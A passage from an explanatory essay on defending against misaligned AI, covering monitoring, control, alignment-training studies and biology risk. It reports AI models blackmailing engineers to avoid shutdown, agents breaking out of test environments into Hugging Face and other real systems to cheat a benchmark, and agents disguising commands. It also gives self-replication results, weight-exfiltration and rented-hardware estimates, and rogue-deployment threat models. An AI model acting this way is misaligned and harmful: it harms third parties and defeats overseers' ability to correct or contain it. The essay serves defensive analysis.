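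Under this arrangement, several systems propose answers to a problem and others check them for errors and deception. Critics object that superintelligent systems would collude against the people asking. Drexler replied that collusion is fragile. It is much harder among many systems with different histories and roles than among a few similar ones. It is also harder when each system makes a single decision without knowing what the others are doing, and any one of them can spoil the plan. Designers can create these conditions, and Drexler thought they would often want to anyway, because varied proposals and criticism produce better answers.

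His argument implies that a group of systems can be more trustworthy than any of its members. Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10) if the critics are independent, but only 30% if they are copies that always reach the same verdict. But independent critics also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 2% of honest answers, at least one of the ten will object to about 18% of them.

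Drexler thought part of the problem remained unsolved. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. He also warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. His argument about collusion concerned systems that answer questions, and it assumed that designers could control what information each one received. That argument is harder to apply to an agent with a company's passwords and access to its network.

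AI has developed only partly as Drexler described. Companies divide work among models, but the models doing different jobs may be closely related. OpenAI, for example, has used its own GPT-5.4 to monitor coding agents inside the company. The millions of copies that Amodei imagines might include groups fine-tuned for particular tasks. These groups might resemble Drexler's specialists, but they would share most of their training, and Drexler listed similarity as a condition that makes collusion easier.

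A more serious objection is that systems can fail in the same way without colluding. Ten models that learned the same wrong idea from the same text could all make the same mistake without communicating. Drexler's safeguards make it hard for systems to coordinate a deception, but shared mistakes like this don't require coordination.

Models from different companies sometimes fail in similar ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional situations, sometimes did things like blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude did this because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not prepare it to act as an agent. They think it fell back on ideas about how an AI behaves from its earlier training text, probably including science fiction.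 They did not establish that other companies' models misbehaved for the same reason, but those models were presumably trained on much of the same fiction.

The researchers also ran into a common-cause failure in their own work. To choose training examples of good behaviour, they tried using the model that normally scored Claude's answers. Training on these examples worked even worse than training on examples from a simpler filter. They believe this was because the scoring model, like Claude, was a poor judge of how to behave in these situations.

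### Checks with different weaknesses

Defenders can get a more independent check by using another developer's model. Hugging Face had this advantage when it used a Chinese company's model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A saboteur or a training mistake at one developer need not affect another developer's model, but the blackmail tests suggest that models from different developers share some faults. Developers might be able to create more variety on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. This is also a reason for caution, because defenders can't tell what a model learned from the last stage of training just by knowing how the developer did it.

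Defenders can also have an older model check a newer one. People have had longer to find the older model's faults, and its training text can't include descriptions of tests that researchers published later. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, used older Claude models whose initial training predated publication of the blackmail test. But older models can behave worse. Anthropic reports that its models have been substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5. An older model is also usually weaker, so it may not understand what the newer one is doing, however many copies the defender runs.

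Human reviewers have not had an AI's training, but they may come to share its mistakes if they rely on its explanations. Their main limitation is time. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 83 hours of work a day. Reviewers who check a random 5% of actions have a 5% chance of checking any particular bad action, but a 92% chance of checking at least one of 50 bad actions. Sampling can therefore work well against repeated misbehaviour, but it protects poorly against a single decisive act.

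People also have to act on the warnings they get. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping their test environments.

Machine-checked proofs depend least on the loyalty of whoever wrote them, because a simple program can check them. Engineers can prove that a program releases a password only to authorised accounts, but nobody knows how to write "this model is loyal" as a mathematical statement and prove it. If the same AI wrote both the requirements and the proof, the proof could be valid even though the requirements left out an important case.

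### How far alignment training carries over

Defenders would need fewer checks if developers could make models reliably loyal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but he remained very worried about future ones. One reason alignment is difficult is that good behaviour in training does not always carry over to new situations.

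Kutasov and colleagues tested this by giving older Claude models extra training and measuring how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. One model misbehaved 22% of the time before the training, and still did 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

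A very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself, although the examples never put it in that position, and it also did better on a broader test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. So some alignment training does carry over widely.

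However, a test result can be misleading if the model was trained on scenarios similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Defenders who chose a model by its blackmail score would have learned little about how it would behave in a real emergency.

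Even tests that the model was not trained to pass can miss rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries under the same conditions. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, hundreds might still fail, and the failure rate could rise if conditions change.

Claude also wrote much of the material in these experiments. The most important step in preparing the advice examples was having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This is a good use of AI, but it lets one model influence another's loyalty, and a subtle flaw in the first could pass to the second.

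AI can do even more of this research by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems already had benchmarks to measure success. The paper cites a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where human judgement is flawed, because their errors can go unnoticed. Determining whether a very capable model is secretly disloyal seems to be that kind of task.

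On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which included both successes and a failure to carry over. But it is a good reason not to assume that the methods that worked on those dilemmas have made newer models loyal in general.

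Lindsey also worries that models are getting harder to monitor. People and other models often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra, although it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

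A better-behaved model can still leave defenders worse off if it is harder to monitor. Suppose serious misbehaviour falls from ten cases per million actions to five, but the share that monitors catch drops from 90% to 60%. Undetected cases then double from one per million actions to two. These figures are invented, but a developer could at least estimate the real ones in tests. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which would give defenders a check that does not depend on what the model writes.

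### Models as powerful insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would rather design systems that don't require much trust. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) advises companies to treat advanced models as insider risks. He writes that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it isn't malicious. Companies already limit powerful employees' access and record what they do. Nadella wants them to do the same with models, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task.

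He thinks models should test one another but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another inside an opaque system. He therefore wants several different models, none of which verifies its own work or controls the evidence about its behaviour. Controls on what a model can do should be outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. The October agents could switch off or remove their own monitoring, so OpenAI had not fully applied that principle to them.

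A great advantage of Nadella's advice is that defenders can follow it without knowing whether a model is loyal. But some of it is getting harder to follow. He calls a readable chain of thought non-negotiable, though he admits that it isn't dependable on its own, and the newest models make it less dependable.

The comparison with employees also has limits, because employees mostly act separately, work at human speed and can go to prison. A thousand copies of one model are more like one person with a thousand jobs. If AI writes the software that restricts AI, the controls may also be less independent than they look. But that software should be much smaller than the systems it protects, so it is one of the best places to use scarce human attention and formal proofs.

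Strict limits on a defender's AI can also slow the defence. If the AI has to wait for a person to approve each urgent patch, machines stay exposed for longer, while a misaligned attacker doesn't have to wait. A large bank can pay someone to be on call all night, but a school or a small water utility may have to choose between giving its AI broad access and leaving a flaw unpatched until morning.

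## From a break-in to lasting control

An AI that breaks into a computer has not yet taken lasting control of anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what an AI would need in order to keep copying itself without help: money, computers, working copies installed on them, and ways around defenders' countermeasures. To cause a lasting loss of control, it would also need power over something people depend on. That makes roughly five steps after a break-in, and defenders can act at each:

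1. Spread. The AI gets from one machine to many. Defenders can divide networks into sections, give each program only the access it needs, and replace stolen passwords quickly.
2. Hardware. It finds computers powerful enough to run on that its developer doesn't control. Developers can limit how much data leaves the machines that store a model's weights, and owners of AI chips can watch for programs they don't recognise.
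3. Money or access. It pays for those computers, or uses them without the owner noticing. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, and banks can freeze suspicious accounts.
4. Survival. It is still there after people discover it and clean up. Defenders can rebuild machines from clean copies and keep backups offline.
5. Reach. It gains power over electricity, water, payments or hospitals. Operators can isolate the most important controls and keep staff who can run them by hand.

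An AI that stays inside its developer's data centre can skip some of this, because it already has hardware and the developer pays for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without direct internet access. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

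OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

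Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But the agents wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This account is more convincing because the researchers could read the agents' reasoning, although they had to rely heavily on AI models to analyse it. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to gain power.

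The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, then combined other people's exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agents had simulated every destructive cloud command instead of running it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace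 investigation* reports that one agent did not delete or reboot anything because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its stolen access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the break-in. Staff then needed to work out what the agents had done in more than 17,000 recorded actions. They tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

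Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It doesn't argue that companies should remove safeguards from commercial models. The case is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but GLM-5.2 mainly reconstructed the attack. Hugging Face still had to close the flaws, rebuild machines and replace credentials.

It is unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. Many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July. OpenAI could have stopped all of its agents, but for more than a week it didn't know it needed to, because it did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July.

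### A clean-up that did not hold

Agents had already taken over the shared service inside OpenAI once, in late June. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had blocked the flaws they had exploited, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages for one another, and the following night one found another way onto the internet.

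On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. So even if defenders stop every agent, later agents may be able to resume the intrusion using keys or code that the defenders didn't remove.

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. If they had a 99% chance of finding each account, independently of the others, they would have had only an 80% chance of finding all 22 (0.99^22), which is why rebuilding is safer than searching. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the model family by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down another version. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding, but even a company's own records may not list everything that is running.

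The agents spread quickly, and what they left behind survived a clean-up. But there is no public evidence that the models ever ran on hardware outside OpenAI's control, and they gained no power over anything the public depends on.

### Warning, negligence or ordinary training?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She was describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved from the simpler cheating of six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

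Cotra fears a route through the AI company itself. Agents would set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They would weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and influence how the company trained later ones. The group might come to control the company as it handed more of its work to AI. In late August Cotra thought that frontier agents would probably be able to start a persistent rogue deployment within six months. The company would keep supplying the agents with hardware and money, so they would not need to find their own.

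Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council but has criticised the company, called the break-in negligence rather than a case of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and had communicated because training rewarded them for it. He said no security engineer would have let such a system run.

OpenAI's own report supports much of this. The company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during training. After the alert on 27 June, staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar, who called the attack "insanely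 noisy" and more a failure of defence than exceptional offence. Hugging Face's tools had detected the attack but did not alert a person in time.

Bruce Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread beyond its author's control, and asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI. Charges might make companies more careful, but they would not reduce an agent's tendency to cheat.

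Misra's explanation is probably right, but it is less reassuring than he makes it sound. OpenAI didn't intend to train agents to attack other companies, and it only discovered how its training had encouraged such behaviour when it investigated afterwards. Cotra's reading could also be right even if OpenAI was negligent. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in but still left OpenAI with agents that would look for another opportunity. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months.

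There is also good evidence that developers can change how agents behave. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions from its commercial products. Even then, a company running millions of agents could still have some that misbehave, and a few might recruit others.

The agents' noise is not very reassuring either, because they had no reason to be quiet, as Nico Waisman of the security company XBOW pointed out. They did try to fool the scorer, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised a command it ran. The examples the researchers saw were all small, but an agent that wanted to survive a clean-up could use the same skill against human investigators, who rely on such records.

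An earlier assessment gives Cotra's concern some support. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The Hugging Face investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it can't show what agents did inside OpenAI afterwards. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer also quotes, noted that public evidence didn't rule out a persistent deployment there, though he doubted one existed.

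Cotra's figure is therefore better read as a judgement of what agents were willing to do together than as a measure of how close they came to lasting control. But agents did gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems in July, which is good reason to take the route through the company seriously.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In every case, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left it connected.

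Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6, unable to abandon its task, broke into outside systems.

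Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to operational failures, but after further tests judged that they showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harmful things to finish the task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

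In tests of Mythos 5, clearer evidence that its environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, since the newer models took such an action only after stating that their environment was simulated.

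Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number, which it wanted so that it could register an email address. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. Payment controls may have kept it from getting a small sum, but it could do without the money. Months of access to powerful computers would be harder to get for free.

A new monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This is bad news for defenders who use AI to watch AI. Anthropic says its live monitors, which can block actions, catch such behaviour reliably. METR is investigating the four cases independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, not among those four, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during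 a British government test that had deliberately given it internet access.

### Does an escaped model need a data centre?

John Thickstun told Ortutay that fears of an internet takeover were "completely unrealistic" for now because the best models need massive data centres just to run, and few computers elsewhere could host them. He would take the fears more seriously if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves onto other systems.

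Suppose a frontier model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Its weights then fill about 1,000 gigabytes. If an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least 1,000 / 80 = 12.5, or 13 accelerators, plus some memory for the work in progress. Two standard AI servers with eight accelerators each would be enough. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the number, usually with some loss of quality:

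| Parameters | Weights at one byte each | Accelerators needed | At half a byte each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 | 7 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 63 | 32 |

Developers need enormous data centres to train such models and serve millions of customers, but one copy can run on much less hardware. Thickstun is still right that most hacked machines would be useless for running one. Home computers have too little memory, and splitting a model among them over the internet would make it extremely slow. A swarm would also need more than one copy. If each copy could run 50 agents at once, 1,200 agents would need 24 copies, or 312 accelerators for the trillion-parameter model.

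Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from new technologies, replied that an AI could pay to rent hardware from a cloud company, or run on hardware rented by people who didn't know it was there. "They can't unplug you", he said of the original developer. At $1 to $2 an hour for each older 80-gigabyte accelerator, renting 13 for a 30-day month would cost about $9,400 to $18,700, and renting the 312 for the swarm would cost roughly $225,000 to $450,000.

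A capable agent might be able to earn or steal the smaller sum. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources, since it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical escaped agent that pays for computers with rewards for reporting software bugs. But the cloud company that owns the rented computers can switch off the AI if it finds out what its customer is running, so the escape works only as long as nobody notices or the company refuses to shut it down.

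The AI would also have to get its weights out. Transferring 1,000 gigabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the transfer would take 100 days. Such a limit helps only if the AI can't change it and somebody investigates unusual traffic.

Smaller models are easier to move and host. In May 2026, four months before Thickstun's comments, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence of the kind he wanted, though not for the largest models. The researchers instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model on it. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, running on one accelerator, copied itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In one demonstration,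 it spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help.

The servers had suitable chips, easily accessible credentials and no serious defences. The researchers also told the agent where to find its target. They think finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle in the real world. The experiment shows that copying is possible under easy conditions, but not that such a model could spread across the internet or would try to without instructions.

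Whether copies multiply or die out depends on how many new ones each copy makes before defenders remove it. This number is roughly

attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal.

Suppose a copy finds one suitable machine a day, has a 6% chance of copying itself to it, and survives for 10 days. It then makes 0.6 new copies on average, so the population shrinks. If it finds one machine an hour, it makes about 14, and the population grows very fast. At that rate, removing each copy after 12 hours would cut the average to 0.72. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without preventing every break-in, but they have to keep the average below one even as the models improve.

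Improvement has been fast. Air and colleagues found that a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model never completed a copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of attempts. An escaped small model would be much less dangerous than a frontier one, but Thickstun's objection will weaken if developers keep fitting more ability into the same hardware.

### Systems with no connection

A Daily Wire critic of the takeover fears also objected that most critical infrastructure in the United States is air-gapped, meaning physically separate from the internet. Air gaps are a good reason not to treat hacking a nuclear reactor as a small step from hacking a website. But the critic's claim is too broad. In 2023, attackers took over an internet-connected controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff had to run the equipment by hand.

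Air gaps also fail when people carry data across them. The Iranian nuclear site that Stuxnet damaged was not connected to the internet, and the malicious software probably got in on a portable drive. Isolating the control systems may not keep a service running either. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's business computers in 2021, the company itself shut down its fuel pipeline for several days.

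Even so, an air gap makes lasting control considerably harder. Malicious software that crosses the gap can still do damage, but the AI that sent it can't easily see the results or send new instructions. To respond to the defenders, the AI would need a human accomplice or a program capable enough to act alone.

AI companies could use the same protection for dangerous tests. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's tests had a connection because some agents needed software packages, and agents got out through the service that supplied the packages. A developer could copy the necessary packages onto a closed system in advance. This would make some tests slower and less realistic, which seems a small drawback when the test is whether a model can hack.

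*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* favours both confining an AI at its developer and protecting the systems it might attack. Protecting those systems would also help against criminals and open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But it is a much larger job than confinement, because it includes every hospital and utility.

### Recovery and shutdown

An attack can disable many computers without giving anyone control of them. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically, made computers unusable around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a US government estimate. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

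In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Most were working again within about a week.

These cases show that people can recover quickly from very widespread damage. They are weaker evidence about an intelligent intruder, because nothing fought back during the repairs. Suppose Maersk had restored 4,500 personal computers a day while an intruder disabled 5% of the working ones each day. Recovery would have taken about 14 days instead of ten. If the intruder had disabled 20% a day, Maersk would never have had more than half its computers working, because with 22,500 working it would have lost 4,500 a day, as many as it restored.

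NotPetya's destructiveness would also be a drawback for an AI seeking lasting control, since wrecked computers can't run it. An AI that controlled its own power stations and repair equipment could tolerate more destruction, but those are much harder to acquire than a botnet. This is another reason to distinguish Amodei's forecast of a damaging botnet from a permanent loss of control.

Switching off an AI is easiest early on, when a developer can end its runs or a cloud company can close an account. Once copies are running in several countries, a shutdown requires cooperation between companies and governments that may not trust one another. Thickstun acknowledged that if a model could copy itself, people might shut it down in one place and then see it appear in Russia, out of their reach.

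*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Governments could try to shut down the whole internet, destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, or send specialised AI after the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable. The internet has no single off switch, and a nuclear explosion could provoke retaliation. Using specialised AI against the rogue one is essentially LeCun's proposal, which looks more promising if defenders act before the rogue AI has spread.

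Officials may also delay shutting down a network if doing so would stop hospitals and water pumps. While they wait for more certainty, an intruder could spread further. They could decide sooner if hospitals had practised working from paper records and water utilities could run their pumps by hand for a few weeks.

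## Threats outside software: biology and institutions

Engineers can rebuild a wrecked computer from a clean copy, but nobody can restore a person who has died of an engineered disease. Extending protection to more people also takes more work outside software. Once a developer has written a patch, copying it to another million machines costs almost nothing, even if some owners take months to install it. But factories have to make vaccines dose by dose, someone has to fit an air filter in each building, and each country has to pass its own laws. So defenders could succeed in protecting software and still lose through biology or their own institutions.

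### Can protection keep up with a disease?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that biology was by far the area that worried him most. Few people have both the skill to release a plague and the wish to do it. People with doctorates in molecular biology usually have careers to lose, and disturbed loners who want to kill strangers usually lack training and discipline. A model that could guide an average person through the work would give those loners an expert's ability.

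Amodei also thinks attack has a natural advantage in biology. Diseases spread by themselves, but people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge populations very quickly. He therefore expects much of the damage to come before any response, and for now he would rely mainly on prevention, such as filters that stop AI models from giving dangerous help. Although he has warned of a persistent botnet, he is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence might keep up if people invest in it.

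Suppose infections double every three days. A thousand unnoticed infections become about a million within a month. If doctors notice the outbreak 15 days sooner, they face about one thirty-second as many cases. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record by reaching the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's warning, which Bengio shares, that a few misaligned AIs might get past a majority of good ones by using technologies that favour attack. Defenders could then lose even with loyal AI as capable as the attacker's.

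Buterin thinks defenders could reverse the balance. In *My response to AI 2027*, he proposes air filters, ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and tests that let people learn within hours that they are infected. He also proposes sensors that detect unknown viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system that communities could manufacture locally. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt quarantine threefold and a crude boost to immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. He gives a rough range of 10- to 20-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles. Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough to stop it, though a tenfold cut would not.

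These figures assume that the measures reach everyone. If each one covers only part of the population, and they work independently, the protection shrinks quickly. An outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new infection on average:

| Share covered by each measure | Cut in transmission | New infections per case if it would otherwise be 3 | If it would otherwise be 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
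| 100% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 6-fold | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3-fold | Just over 1 | 5.2 |

At 75% coverage, the measures would stop a moderately contagious disease but not one like measles. At 50%, they would stop neither. But unlike vaccines, filters work against diseases nobody has identified yet.

Amodei also wants early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines, so he and Buterin disagree mostly about timing. Buterin was answering a scenario in which AI has cured cancer by 2029, and he agreed that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. Few buildings have this equipment now, so Amodei is probably right about the next few years. Buterin could still be right about the 2030s if governments start paying for it.

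Buterin says his argument does not cover mirror life. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and natural defences might be unable to break them down. He also relies on deterrence, which would not stop a terrorist who expects to die.

According to Amodei, the best objection to his case is that being able to do something terrible doesn't make people want to do it. The months of careful work involved may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but that the risk becomes serious across millions of users over a few years.

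### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

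Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI came to see it as less useful as the weeks passed.

Only nine people finished, so the trial provides little evidence about AI's effect on completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the chance of success with AI runs from about a quarter of the chance without it to 2.6 times that chance.

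Other measurements slightly favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei wrote that by Anthropic's measurements, mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but fits poorly with a tripling, though Anthropic may have been measuring different tasks.

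The result is a poor guide to later models. The newest models in the trial were released in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that better models, more practised users and specialised tools could change the outcome. They also say their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder than its tasks.

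AI already helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, and the paper's description of "4.16 times more accurate" is based on a ratio of odds. The contrast suggests that in mid-2025 the main obstacle was practical skill rather than knowledge. A misaligned AI might get around that obstacle by hiring trained people who did not know what their work was for, which a trial of unaided novices can't measure.

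In 2026 Anthropic assessed its models against two thresholds. In September, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the lower one, which covers chemical and biological weapons that are not novel. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which covers novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The September judgement does not contradict the trial, because a company can reasonably take precautions before it has proof of danger.

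### Could AI kill everyone?

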